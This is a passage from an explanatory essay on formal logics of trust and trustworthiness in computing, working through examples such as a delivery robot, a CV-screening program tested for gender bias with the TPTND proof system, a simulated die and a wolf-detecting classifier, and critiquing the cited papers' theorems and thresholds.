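They also define "strong dependence", which ought to help describe reliance. Roughly, Ana depends on the robot for a delivery at threshold q if she gives the delivery a probability below q, but the right intention on the robot's part would raise it to q. With the figures above, she depends on the robot at a threshold of 0.9 but not at 0.8, because at 0.8 she is already confident enough. But she still relies on the robot, because nobody else is bringing her insulin. A definition of reliance should count her as relying on it even when it is likely to deliver.

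Huang and colleagues prove that, if the truster can observe everything, including the trustee's intentions, disposition trust at q holds exactly when the outcome has the required probability under every intention the trustee might form. In this case, the condition for Ana's trust can also be stated in terms of the robot alone.

### What a computer can check

One reason to write such definitions is so that software can apply them. In model checking, a program takes a formula and a description of a system, and works out whether the formula is true of the system. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is undecidable for their full logic, meaning that no program could answer correctly in every case.

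The proof uses probabilistic automata, which are simple machines that read a string of letters and move at random from state to state. Mathematicians already knew that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether some string would take it to an accepting state with at least a given probability. Huang and colleagues turn the letters into an agent's observations, so the question becomes whether the agent could ever believe, with at least that probability, that the machine is in an accepting state. Since no program can answer this for every machine, no program can check every formula about belief, even with a single agent.

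Restricted versions of the logic can be computationally manageable. One leaves out "always" and "until" and limits how deeply beliefs about beliefs can be nested. It can handle questions such as whether Ana will trust the robot at 0.8 after its next move, but the computing time may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Another version allows "always" but limits formulas to one agent's beliefs and trust, and requires goals and intentions not to depend on beliefs. The fastest version takes only polynomial time, so it remains practical for much larger systems. However, it covers little more than questions of one form, such as whether, once the box has arrived, Ana will eventually be certain of this with probability 0.95. Huang and colleagues propose to build software for the first version because the restrictions on the others make them less practical.

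### Actual trust

Suppose the robot has made 500 deliveries without a failure, but its battery is now nearly flat. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that past success is not enough. It calls trust that rests on an agent's record "typical trust", and defines "actual trust" by what the agent can do from its current state. It also cites research on emergency evacuations in which people trusted robots too much even after seeing them malfunction.

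Their formula Tᵢ(Γ, φ) means that i trusts the group Γ, which may have only one member, to bring about φ. It is true if two conditions hold:

- In every state that i cannot tell apart from the real one, Γ has an action that makes φ true at the next step, whatever everyone else does.
- φ is among the goals that all members of Γ intend to achieve.

If Ana cannot see the battery level, she has to consider a state in which the robot cannot reach her, so she does not trust it, even if the battery is full. If the app shows her a full battery, she may trust the robot. She does not need to know which action would work, only that one exists.

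The outcome is open because other agents can act in different ways, and the logic treats the "environment" as one of them. The logic has no probabilities, so the robot must succeed whatever they do. If a parked van could block the pavement and the robot has no way round, Ana does not trust it, however rare such vans are. Huang and colleagues would let her set a probability threshold instead.

The second condition matters most for groups. A larger group can do at least as much as a smaller one if its members cooperate, so without this condition Ana would have to trust any group that includes a capable robot. Akintunde and colleagues prove that trust in a group need not extend to a larger group containing it. For example, if the robot is joined by a rival company's drone whose goal is to keep the insulin from arriving, Ana no longer trusts the group.

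The condition also allows Ana to rely on the robot without trusting it. She may know that the insulin will arrive at the next step whatever anyone does, because the robot is already rolling down the ramp into her shop. If "the insulin arrives" is not among the robot's goals, she does not trust it to bring this about. Whether she trusts the robot therefore depends on which goals the modeller lists for it. Akintunde and colleagues assume that every agent declares its intentions publicly and keeps them whatever happens. This assumption avoids the problem of finding out an AI system's true intentions, which they acknowledge is still open. For a delivery robot, the list of goals could be the company's published schedule, but for an agent built on a language model, its operator's published instructions may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

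In return, checking becomes much easier, because the definition translates into an established logic of strategy and knowledge whose model-checking problem is decidable, and software for it already exists. Akintunde and colleagues leave empirical tests to future work.

They still suggest using track records to narrow down the candidates. To check whether the robot can deliver, the software needs a description of what the robot can do in each state and what each action would lead to. An engineer can write this for a battery and a set of wheels, but usually not for an opaque system such as a large neural network that steers by camera. Someone then has to estimate from repeated runs how the network behaves, so Ana's trust again depends on a record of past performance.

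## A proof system that certifies a CV-screening program

Some logicians define trustworthiness directly in terms of such a record. *Probabilistic typed natural deduction for trustworthy computations* (D'Asaro and Primiero 2021) introduced a proof system that models trustworthiness "as a safety property". A program is safe in this sense if it does only what people intended it to do, within a margin that allows for chance. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero 2022) extended the system, and a revised version appeared in a journal in 2025. A process is trustworthy for a given output if the share of runs that produce the output is close enough to the probability the output ought to have. The system has no operator for beliefs or goals, which Ana's trust in the delivery robot depended on.

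The system is called Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction (TPTND). Natural deduction is a style of proof in which each symbol has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. For example, we may introduce "and" once we have proved both A and B, and eliminate it by going from "A and B" to A. TPTND has both kinds of rules for the verdicts Trust and UTrust. "Typed" means each statement pairs a process with a type of output.

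D'Asaro and colleagues illustrate the system with a closed-source program that shortlists CVs. An employer who buys it cannot read the code but can submit CVs and see which ones it shortlists. The employer wants to know whether the program is biased against women.

### Reading the notation

The simplest statement gives the probability that an output ought to have:

x : female (0.52)

Here x is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance. It stands for the sex of a shortlisted candidate, and the statement gives it the value "female" with probability 0.52. One can write this statement without having run the program. The general form is x : α (a), where α is any output and a is its theoretical probability. D'Asaro and colleagues print the probability as a subscript.

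A statement about the program itself also includes the number of runs:

c₁₀ : female (expected 0.52)

Here c stands for the program and 10 for the number of runs, each of which fills one place on the shortlist. The statement gives the expected share of women over those runs. That share works out to 5.2 women, but the actual number must be whole, so the actual share will differ at least a little.

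After the test, the employer can write down what happened:

c₁₀ : female (3/10)

This records that three of the ten shortlisted candidates were women. In general, tₙ : α (f) means that process t gave output α with frequency f in n runs.

These statements usually depend on assumptions, which TPTND lists to the left of a symbol called the turnstile, ⊢. The list is the context, and it consists mostly of assumed probabilities. For a fair die, the context gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. For the CV program we could write

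{x : female (0.52), x : male (0.48)} ⊢ c₁₀ : female (expected 0.52)

which means that if the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, we should expect 52% women. We build a context by starting from an empty list and adding outputs, as long as the probabilities of a variable's outputs do not add up to more than 1. A context can also contain a plain fact. For instance, x : female ⊢ y : shortlisted (0.1) means that an applicant has a 10% chance of a place given that she is a woman.

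The employer does not know the probabilities with which the program selects men and women. TPTND represents this with an "unknown" context, which assigns each output the whole range from 0 to 1. The ordinary rules cannot derive anything from it, because they add or multiply definite numbers. But we can still count the program's outputs. If Δ is the unknown context, the judgement Δ ⊢ c₁₀ : female (3/10) records the result of ten runs of an opaque program, and the rules for Trust and UTrust accept it as a premise. Only the reference distribution, which D'Asaro and colleagues usually call Γ, has to be explicit.

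### Four rules for two verdicts

The rule IT introduces Trust. It has three premises:

Γ ⊢ x : α (a)

Δ ⊢ uₙ : α (f)

|a − f| ≤ ε(n)

From these we may derive

Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(uₙ : α (f)).

Under this rule, process u is trustworthy with respect to output α if the reference gives α the probability a, u produced α with frequency f in n runs, and the gap between a and f is within the threshold ε(n). The rule IUT has the same first two premises, but its third is |a − f| > ε(n), and it derives Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(uₙ : α (f)). Every test therefore yields exactly one of the two verdicts.

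The other two rules go from a verdict to a range of probabilities. ET eliminates Trust:

from Γ ⊢ Trust(uₙ : α (f)), derive Γ, xᵤ : α [a − ε(n), a + ε(n)] ⊢ uₙ : α (f).

The variable xᵤ describes the process's own behaviour, so the rule adds to the context the assumption that the process's probability of producing α lies within ε(n) of the reference. EUT eliminates UTrust and adds the opposite assumption, that this probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1 but outside that range:

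from Γ ⊢ UTrust(uₙ : α (f)), derive Γ, xᵤ : α ([0, 1] − [a − ε(n), a + ε(n)]) ⊢ uₙ : α (f).

The threshold depends on the application. One option is the margin of a 95% interval around the reference. For a reference of 0.52, this margin is about 0.31 after ten runs and 0.18 after 30. If women fill three of ten places, the gap is 0.22, which is below the threshold, so IT gives Trust, and ET gives a range from 0.21 to 0.83. If they fill seven of 30, the gap is 0.29, which is above the threshold, so IUT gives UTrust, and EUT gives a range below 0.34 or above 0.70.

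These ranges are centred on the reference, while an estimate of what the program does should be centred on the observed frequency. The range that ET supplies includes 0.83, for example, yet if the program selected women with that probability, the chance of women filling three or fewer of ten places would be less than one in a thousand. D'Asaro and colleagues provide a further rule, contraction, which picks a single value from a range, such as the value that makes the observed frequency most likely. If a die of unknown make shows four sixes in ten throws, contraction can narrow the range for a six from [0, 1] to 0.4. Applied to the two ranges above, it would pick 0.30 and about 0.23, the observed frequencies.

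### The verdicts on the CV program

D'Asaro and colleagues use the Italian population, with 52% women, as their reference. They sort the program's outputs into four categories, according to whether the applicant is male or female and whether the program shortlists the CV, but their derivations use only the share of women on the shortlist. When three of the ten shortlisted applicants are women, the proof runs as follows.

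1. {x : female (0.52)} is a distribution. This is the reference.
2. {} ⊢ c₁₀ : female (0.3). The context is empty because they assume nothing about the program.
3. 0.52 lies in the interval [0.0667, 0.6525].
4. Therefore, by IT, Γ ⊢ Trust(c₁₀ : female (0.3)).

Step 3 uses an "exact" 95% interval, which statisticians calculate from the probability of each possible number of women rather than from the approximation used for the coin. This differs slightly from the stated rule because the interval extends 0.23 below the observed frequency and 0.35 above it, so no single ε(n) describes it. The difference does not affect the paper's three examples, since margins around the reference give the same verdicts.

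| Reference share of women | Women on the shortlist | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 3 of 10 | 0.0667 to 0.6525 | Trust |
| 0.52 | 7 of 30 | 0.10 to 0.42 | UTrust |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 0.0667 to 0.6525 | UTrust |

With a reference of 0.52 and ten places, the result is Trust for any number of women from two to eight. D'Asaro and colleagues also allow nine, but this seems to be a slip, since the exact interval for nine in ten starts at about 0.55, above the reference. With 30 places, the acceptable range is 10 to 21.

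The first two rows of the table could describe the same program at different times. If it selects three women for the first ten places and four for the next 20, a rule called "update" pools the two records into seven of 30, and the result changes from Trust to UTrust. The result can also change from UTrust to Trust. In another of the paper's examples, a die is compared with a fair one and shows five fives in ten throws, which gives UTrust. After 20 more throws with only three fives, the pooled record gives Trust.

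A verdict of Trust means only that the test has failed to find a bias against women, which is much weaker than showing that there is none. The interval from 0.0667 to 0.6525 contains 0.52, but it also contains 0.1, so the same shortlist would get a verdict of Trust against a reference on which women should get one place in ten.

### Who chooses the 0.52

The first and third rows of the table describe the same ten decisions by the same program. It is trustworthy if women should have 52% of the places and untrustworthy if they should have 70%. The logic gives no reason to prefer either number. D'Asaro and colleagues make the same point with a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. The coin gets UTrust if we assume it is fair, but Trust if we assume it is biased, with a 0.3 probability of heads. A software company could improve its verdict by persuading the buyer to accept a lower reference.

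The general population is itself a questionable reference. Suppose that 700 women and 300 men apply for 100 places, and the program shortlists 52 women and 48 men. It matches the reference exactly and earns Trust. But it has shortlisted only about 7% of the women and 16% of the men. Now suppose that 300 women and 700 men apply, and the program shortlists 10% of each. Women get 30 of the 100 places, and the program earns UTrust although it treated both groups alike.

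TPTND can express a better standard for this purpose. We could use the conditional statements described above to require that women and men have the same probability of being shortlisted, and test this with data from the four categories. Someone would still have to decide whether equal rates are the right standard. If one group has had fewer chances to gain the required experience, an employer might have reasons to aim for something else.

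A reference taken from past practice can contain the same bias as the software being tested, even though it seems a neutral choice. Primiero and D'Asaro give the example of Amazon, whose recruiting software learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and came to favour men. A tester who took the reference from the same ten years would have compared the software with data that had the same imbalance, and might well have certified it.

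In *Proof-checking bias in labeling methods* (2022), Primiero and D'Asaro adapt TPTND to test for bias. They replace the gap between two numbers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one whole distribution is from another. In their example, the reference distribution is one-third men and two-thirds women, and a classifier labels 60 of 140 people as male and 80 as female. The divergence is about 0.028, well below their threshold of 0.2, so they conclude that the classifier is fair. At that threshold, it could label anything from 11% to 59% of people as male and still pass. Yet the 95% interval for 60 in 140 runs from about 0.35 to 0.51 and excludes one-third, so the original TPTND rules would give UTrust on the same record. Primiero and D'Asaro acknowledge that they still need a less arbitrary way to set thresholds.

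They also point out that the method checks only whether outcomes are fair, because it compares the outputs with a reference they assume to be fair. A program could give women exactly 52% of the places by rejecting every mother and accepting more women without children, and the verdict on "female" would still be Trust. A separate test on the output "mother" would reveal the problem, but only if someone thought to run it.

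Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, in *Prior to Trust* (2024), describe the reference as a model of expected behaviour that is "normatively or ethically desirable", and they treat every verdict as relative to an output and to a person with certain expectations. They also say that this kind of trust measures a system's reliability against a benchmark. On this reading, TPTND requires no motive or commitment beyond reliability, and the ethical content is in the number that the tester compares the program with. The tester therefore determines what the system ought to do, whereas for Simion and Kelp the system's function determines this.

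### Combining processes

Employers rarely use one program on its own, so TPTND has rules for calculating the probabilities of combined outputs or processes. If outputs of one process exclude each other, we add their probabilities. For example, a fair die shows a one or a three with probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. We can then compare this with the observed frequency of a one or a three, which is 3/6 in the throws 1, 3, 5, 1, 2, 6.

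If two processes are independent, we multiply the probabilities of their outcomes. D'Asaro and colleagues take one die that shows a one with probability 2/3 and another that shows a two with probability 1/6. The pair should show "one, two" with probability 1/9, and it does so in two of their 18 sample throws.

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong result when the processes share a cause. In another example, a master process outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and controls two other processes. If it outputs 0, both of them must output 0. If it outputs 1, each of them independently outputs 1 half the time. Each therefore outputs 1 in a quarter of all runs. Multiplying gives a one in 16 chance that both output 1, but the true figure is one in eight. Two recruitment programs that learned from the same biased CVs could be related in a similar way. TPTND therefore allows multiplication only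 for independent contexts, or once the context specifies the shared cause's output.

An arrow expresses dependence. Suppose that whenever a fair coin lands heads, a second coin lands tails with probability 0.45. We write this as heads → tails, with an expected probability of 0.45. To eliminate the arrow, we multiply by the probability of heads, which gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for heads followed by tails.

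The system's rules for test records treat frequencies like probabilities, which can be misleading. In an example from the journal version, one coin lands heads in two of three throws and another lands tails in one of three. The rule gives the pair "heads, tails" a frequency of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. But if the pair is thrown three times, the frequency can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The 2/9 is an estimate of how often the pair would occur in the long run, although it is written as a count.

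TPTND also has rules for revising the probability of a hypothesis, which a confidence interval does not provide. Suppose a bag holds two fair coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and two that land heads 90% of the time. We draw a coin without looking and toss it three times, getting two heads. The probability that it is fair rises from 0.40 to about 0.46. An employer might want the probability that a CV program is fair, but the program was not drawn at random from a known set. The employer would therefore have to choose the starting probability, which is a further judgement on top of the choice of reference.

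### What the theorems establish

The first main theorem is that if a process gives output α with probability a, the gap between a and the observed frequency of α shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows, with probability 1. This makes precise the tendency described earlier for coin tosses. D'Asaro and colleagues derive the theorem from the strong law of large numbers, a standard theorem about averages, and extend it to combinations of processes.

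The theorem implies that the share of women on the CV program's shortlists will approach the program's own probability, which may be 20% rather than 52%. It assumes that this probability is the same in every run, so it doesn't apply if the vendor updates the program halfway through the test. Its main use is to justify testing, because it guarantees that a long enough record of an unchanging process will reveal the process's true probability.

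A further theorem, called progress, applies this to the verdicts. If a process's true probability is within the threshold, a long enough series of runs will lead to Trust, and otherwise the process is untrustworthy. The proof keeps the threshold fixed while the number of runs grows. If the threshold instead shrinks as the number of runs grows, as a 95% margin does, even a tiny real difference from the reference will eventually lead to UTrust.

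The preservation theorem is meant to let engineers certify parts separately. It states that when several processes each receive Trust, certain ways of combining them produce a process that also receives Trust. Not every rule can preserve Trust. Suppose the program selects junior and senior women each 4 percentage points too often and the threshold is 0.05. Both outputs receive Trust, but the combined output "woman" is 8 points too frequent and receives UTrust. An earlier version of the paper excluded the rule for adding outputs but kept the one for subtracting them, which can also widen the gap. In the journal version, D'Asaro and colleagues also drop the subtraction rule and claim preservation only for multiplying independent processes and for introducing and eliminating the arrow.

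Even the shorter list is too long. The proof assumes that when we multiply two frequencies, the gap for the pair is no bigger than the larger of the two individual gaps. If two programs should each give the correct output with probability 0.9, and both do so in every test run, each gap is 0.1, within a threshold of 0.15. But the pair should be correct with probability 0.81, and its calculated frequency is 1, so the gap is 0.19 and the pair gets UTrust. Eliminating the arrow also involves multiplication, so the same problem arises there.

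There are two ways to repair the theorem. The gap for a pair is never more than the sum of the two separate gaps, so a threshold of 0.30 for the pair would be safe in this example. The original claim also holds if no probability or frequency exceeds one half, as is usual with dice. As the theorem stands, an employer who buys two certified programs cannot assume that the pair is trustworthy.

These theorems concern how records and rules behave, not whether the rules are sound and complete. Settling that question requires a class of models, and logicians have since supplied possible-worlds models for it.

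### What the proof adds to a statistical test

The step that decides between Trust and UTrust is a standard hypothesis test. A statistician given the reference, the three women in ten places and the 95% level would reach the same result without using a formal logic. D'Asaro and colleagues accept that their rule mimics standard statistical inference, and say the benefit comes from combining it with automated deduction.

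One advantage of TPTND is that the assumptions appear in the proof, because nobody can derive Trust without writing down a reference, a record and a threshold. An applicant's lawyer who objects to the 0.52 can replace it with another figure and see whether the verdict changes. A tester who only reports that a program is "unbiased (p > 0.05)" may not say which population they had in mind.

Software can also check the proof line by line, which matters more when the verdict depends on many steps. For a single shortlist the check is trivial. But if one program extracts qualifications from the CVs, another ranks them and a third schedules interviews, an auditor would have to combine many probabilities and could easily multiply two that are not independent. A proof checker would reject that step. Such checking is still mostly a prospect for systems like this. An older system for trust in deterministic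 programs, on which TPTND builds, runs in the proof checker Coq, but D'Asaro and colleagues list a Coq version for probabilistic programs as future work.

A proof checker verifies the steps and takes the premises as given, so the derivation would be just as valid if the tester had miscounted the women or tried the program only on CVs from recent graduates. TPTND can at least make part of the record explicit, because its "sampling" rule derives the frequency 3/10 from ten separate statements, one for each run. *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) also reduces the dependence on reported figures, by building the runs into the formal system. TPTND reasons from a description of a process, which may be incomplete, whereas this calculus represents the program itself and extracts the probabilities as the program runs. That suits a programmer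 with access to the code better than an employer who bought a closed product.

A certificate also does not settle whether to accept a particular output. Petrolo and colleagues imagine a certified classifier that identifies wolves in photographs and mislabels a Siberian husky as a wolf. Someone who knows little about dogs accepts the label because they have evidence that the classifier behaves as expected. A dog trainer has the same evidence and agrees that the classifier is trustworthy, since one mistake barely affects its record, but recognises the husky and rejects the label. Petrolo and colleagues therefore distinguish trust based only on test results from a stronger kind, which also requires the output to fit what the person already believes. Similarly, a recruiter who knows that a rejected applicant is excellent can overrule the program without disputing its certificate.

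## A possible-worlds model of a die, and what a tester may know

An employer can use the rules of TPTND to derive a verdict on a CV program whose workings may be hidden, but the rules do not settle what makes the verdict true. Kubyshkina and Primiero (2022), in *Towards a Relational Semantics for Evaluating Trustworthiness*, observed that nobody had given the system a class of possible-worlds models. They supply one in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations* (2024). These models describe the whole situation, including facts that a tester lacks, so they can also be used to define what the tester knows.

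The main example is a program that simulates throws of a die. In 18 throws, it shows 1 once, 3 three times and 5 eight times. The reference is a fair die.

### Six possible outcomes and eighteen actual throws

The theoretical model represents the die as it ought to behave. It has six worlds, one for each face. The sentence x : 3, "the idealised die shows a three", is true in one of them and false in the other five. Probabilities belong to the model as a whole and not to any single world. The sentence x : 3 (1/6) is true of this model because a three comes up in one of its six worlds. In general, x : α (a) is true when

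a = (number of worlds with output α) / (number of worlds).

Every world counts equally, so a modeller represents unequal probabilities by repeating outputs across worlds. If a loaded die should show a six half the time and each other face one time in ten, ten worlds are enough, with a six in five of them and each other face in one. For the CV program, Kubyshkina and Primiero use 50 worlds, 26 of which select a woman, to get the reference value of 0.52. The population figure they cite is 51.28%, which would take 1,250 worlds to represent exactly. Since the models are finite, they cannot represent irrational probabilities, but a nearby fraction is close enough in practice.

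A model can cover two processes at once. A die and a coin need 12 worlds, one for each combination of face and side. To find the probability of a three given heads, we discard the six worlds with tails. One of the six remaining worlds has a three, so the probability is 1/6.

However, the definition gives the probability of a pair of outputs by multiplying their separate probabilities instead of counting worlds. Both methods give 1/12 for "three and heads", but they disagree about the two processes that share a master process. Both processes output a 1 in only one of the eight equally likely worlds that represent this case, so counting gives the correct 1/8, while multiplying gives 1/16. Kubyshkina and Primiero intend the formula for independent processes, but their truth condition for pairs does not require independence.

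The empirical model represents the test. It has 18 worlds, one for each throw, so its worlds are actual events, not alternatives to one another. In Kubyshkina and Primiero's illustration, the throws come in this order:

5, 2, 5, 4, 3, 5, 5, 3, 5, 1, 4, 5, 4, 5, 6, 2, 5, 3

The frequency of an output is the share of worlds in which it appears, so threes have a frequency of 3/18 and fives 8/18. A formula about a frequency also lists the throws it covers. Threes make up one-sixth of throws 1 to 6 but one-third of throws 5 to 10, and these statements are consistent because they cover different sets of throws.

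This freedom lets a seller select throws dishonestly. Throws 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 contain exactly one five, so reporting only those six would make the die seem to have the right share of fives. The formulas of TPTND give only the number of runs. Kubyshkina and Primiero consider the list of throws unimportant for calculating, but a buyer who has it can see that some are missing.

### Trust for threes, UTrust for fives

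The joint model consists of the theoretical model and the empirical model side by side. The sentence Trust(t : α (f)), about a process t and a list of n test runs, is true in the joint model if and only if:

- the theoretical model gives α the probability a;
- the empirical model gives α the frequency f over those n runs;
- |a − f| ≤ ε(n).

For UTrust, the gap must exceed ε(n). The tester chooses the threshold, as in TPTND. For the die, Kubyshkina and Primiero use the approximate 95% interval around the observed frequency and check whether it contains 1/6 (about 0.167).

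| Output | Observed frequency | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/18, about 0.167 | −0.0055 to 0.3388 | Trust |
| 5 | 8/18, about 0.444 | 0.2149 to 0.6740 | UTrust |

The lower end for threes is negative only because the interval is an approximation. Ones, which came up once, also get UTrust.

The verdict therefore applies to an output, not to the die as a whole. A gambler who bets on threes has no reason to complain about these 18 throws, but one who bets against fives does. Petrolo and colleagues give the more practical example of a system that answers questions well about historical events but not about current ones, and so would be trustworthy only for historical answers. Kubyshkina and Primiero allow testers to reserve "trustworthy" for systems whose outputs are all known and all pass, a standard the die does not meet.

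Making trustworthiness relative in this way fits Baier's account, on which we always trust somebody with something in particular. But the verdict also depends on how the tester groups the outputs. The 18 throws include 12 odd numbers, compared with the nine we would expect from a fair die. An interval calculated in the same way runs from about 0.45 to 0.88 and contains 0.5, so the die gets Trust for "odd" despite its many fives, which the shortage of ones partly offsets.

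Kubyshkina and Primiero describe Trust and UTrust as exclusive but not exhaustive. With a fixed threshold and a correctly stated frequency, exactly one of them is true. But if the frequency in the formula differs slightly from the record, such as 4/18 for threes, both are false.

### Do the rules and the models agree?

Kubyshkina and Primiero prove that TPTND is sound for these models, meaning that any verdict we can derive from a context is true in every joint model in which the context is true. They check the rules one by one. The rule that introduces Trust needs little checking, because its three premises match the three conditions above.

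Soundness lets a logician show that no derivation of a given kind exists, by describing a joint model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the employer's two certified programs should each be correct with probability 0.9. A suitable theoretical model has 100 worlds, with each program correct in 90 of them and both correct in 81. In the empirical model, both programs are correct in all ten runs. With the threshold of 0.15, each program gets Trust but the pair gets UTrust. Given soundness, no TPTND proof can derive Trust for the pair from the two separate verdicts alone.

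Completeness is the converse. If a verdict is true in every joint model in which the context is true, the rules should let us derive it. Kubyshkina and Primiero state this as a theorem, but the printed proof has a gap. They start from a sentence that we cannot derive from a set of premises, argue that it does not follow from any one premise alone, and conclude that it does not follow from all of them together. The last step fails, as the verdict on threes illustrates, because neither the reference nor the record alone guarantees Trust, but the two together do. The theorem may still be true, but it needs a proof that deals with all the premises at once.

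Even if the rules and models matched completely, that would only weakly support the definition of trustworthiness, because both contain that definition. A philosopher who thinks trustworthiness requires more than a small gap between two numbers would object to the truth condition as much as to the rule.

### When does a tester know?

Eighteen throws are a finite record, and the die may behave differently tomorrow. Kubyshkina and Primiero therefore distinguish a process that is trustworthy over a series of tests from one that is known to be. They add an operator K, for knowledge. K(Trust) is true for a series of tests if:

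- Trust is true for that series;
- Trust remains true however many later tests we add to the record.

K(UTrust) works in the same way.

A relation in time connects the worlds of the empirical model and shows which tests are later. In the logic used for Ana and the delivery robot, the worlds that mattered were those that fit her beliefs. Here each throw is connected to itself and to all the throws before it, in a single line that starts with a first throw. From throw 6 we can look at throws 1 to 6 but not ahead to throw 7.

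In Kubyshkina and Primiero's example, a die shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 once each, and then only sixes. Over the first six throws, the frequency of ones is 1/6, so the die gets Trust for ones. As the sixes accumulate, that frequency falls towards zero and eventually differs from 1/6 by more than the threshold. The die was trustworthy for ones over the first six throws, but it was not known to be.

Kubyshkina and Primiero suggest throw 12 as a point at which Trust has failed. With the type of interval they used for the 18 throws, the die would keep Trust for ones through throw 17 and lose it at throw 18. It gets UTrust for sixes sooner, at throw 10, when half of the throws are sixes. Every later throw is also a six, so this verdict never changes, and from throw 10 the die is known to be untrustworthy for sixes.

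The CV program is a less artificial example. Its result was Trust when women had filled three of the first ten places, and UTrust when they had filled seven of the first 30. On this definition, the employer did not know after ten places that the program was trustworthy.

Another die, by contrast, shows 1 to 6 in order and repeats the sequence for ever. The frequency of ones stays close to 1/6, so Trust still holds as throws are added, and K(Trust) is true after six throws. This works only if the later throws are consecutive. If a tester could add only throws 7, 13, 19 and 25, which are all ones, half of the ten recorded throws would be ones and Trust would fail. Kubyshkina and Primiero chose the orderly die for simplicity and note that no real die behaves like this. The condition would be much harder to meet with a real die.

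Calling the orderly die trustworthy is also strange. Anyone who has seen the last throw can predict the next, so no casino would use it. The verdict doesn't reflect this because it depends only on how often each face appears. A tester could detect the pattern by treating pairs of successive throws as outputs. A one followed by a two should make up 1/36 of the pairs, but it makes up about 1/6 of them.

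After six throws, the two dice have the same record. Yet K(Trust) is true of the orderly die and false of the one that turns to sixes, because of throws that nobody has made yet. A tester with one of these dice cannot tell which one she has. If we treated her as we treated Ana, she would have to consider a future in which only sixes follow, so she would not know that her die is trustworthy, whichever one she had.

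K is therefore more about how the process goes on behaving than about the tester's state of mind. Goldman's reliabilism is similar, because a coffee drinker's belief can be justified without any evidence that the machine is reliable. But Durán and Formanek asked scientists to give reasons for considering a method reliable, and Genco requires the user of a program to know that there is a justification. The only evidence that Kubyshkina and Primiero's operator requires is a test that the process has passed so far.

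K adds to Trust only persistence, which ordinary definitions of reliability already include. So a process that satisfies K(Trust) is closer to being reliable than one that satisfies Trust alone, but it has no property beyond reliability as a result.

### A dog trainer rejects a label

Kubyshkina and Primiero call the operator K a preliminary extension of their models. It represents a single agent with no other beliefs, whereas real users of a system know different things about the world. This matters for the classifier that mislabels a husky as a wolf. A novice and a dog trainer both know of its good test record, but only the novice accepts the label. Petrolo and colleagues use the case to define two kinds of trust:

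- An agent trusts₁ a system if the agent has evidence that the system's output accords with the behaviour the agent expects of it.
- An agent trusts₂ a system if the agent trusts₁ it and its output is compatible with the agent's "pragmatic background".

The background is the set of beliefs the agent held before using the system. Education, experience, culture and moral principles may all have shaped these beliefs. On this account, the novice trusts the classifier in both senses, while the trainer trusts₁ it but does not trust₂ it.

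Before defining trust₁, Petrolo and colleagues list two necessary conditions for the novice's attitude. The novice must know that the classifier is trustworthy, meaning that it behaves as expected in any situation the novice considers, and must have evidence for this. The definition mentions only the evidence, so it is much easier to satisfy. A tester with six good throws has such evidence even about the die that later turns to sixes.

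Trust₂ is not necessarily better founded than trust₁. People who know nothing about dogs have few beliefs for a label to contradict, so they will trust₂ nearly every label the classifier produces. A recruiter with the prejudice that women make poor engineers may reject a correct recommendation because it conflicts with that belief. Petrolo and colleagues acknowledge that the attitudes involved in trust₂ may have no direct connection with the system.

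### Frequencies and prior beliefs

Petrolo and colleagues associate the two kinds of trust with two schools of statistics. For frequentists, an event's probability is the share of trials in which it would occur if the trials went on for ever. Bayesians also assign probabilities to statements, according to how certain somebody is of them.

Trust₁ has a frequentist reading. The observer compares the proportion of tests in which the classifier correctly labelled a wolf with the expected probability. Petrolo and colleagues link this to the p-value, which is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis is true. For the simulated die, the hypothesis is that the die is fair. A fair die would show eight or more fives in 18 throws only about 0.5% of the time, so the fives are strong evidence against it. The calculation does not depend on anyone's prior beliefs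 about the die.

Trust₂ has a Bayesian reading, on which the observer's background provides a prior probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the animal is a wolf once the label is known:

P(wolf | label) = P(label | wolf) × P(wolf) / P(label)

Suppose the tests showed that the classifier gives the label "wolf" to 95% of wolves and 5% of huskies. The novice cannot tell the two apart and starts with a 50% probability that the animal is a wolf. The label raises this to 95%. The trainer has looked at the picture and thinks there is only a 1% chance that it shows a wolf. The label raises her probability to about 16%, so she still believes the animal is a husky. The arithmetic is the same as for the sepsis alarm, where an alarm from the same program deserved less belief in a hospital with fewer infections.

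The two observers' different starting probabilities are enough to explain their disagreement if both take the likelihood, P(label | wolf) in this version of the formula, from the shared test record. Petrolo and colleagues suggest that the observers also differ over the likelihood, but the explanation doesn't require that.

But the Bayesian reading does not quite match the definition of trust₂. Suppose the classifier calls only one husky in 10,000 a wolf. The trainer's probability that the picture shows a wolf would then rise from 1% to about 99%, and she ought to conclude that she misjudged it. Yet she still does not trust₂ the classifier, because trust₂ depends only on whether the output is compatible with her prior belief, and this label contradicts it. Petrolo and colleagues also do not say how improbable an output must be to count as incompatible.

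They leave a formal system for the two kinds of trust to future research. The group's closest later work may be *A logic for reasoning about (negative) trust under uncertainty* (Doneda, Genco and Primiero, 2025). Its logic is meant for situations where people must rely on what others tell them because they cannot check it, and where both the claims and their acceptance can come in degrees. It has proof rules and possible-worlds models, connected by soundness and completeness theorems. Like Liau's logic, it concerns agents who receive information from one another. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2026) returns to comparing a process with a reference and applies this comparison to copies.

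### What the logicians concede

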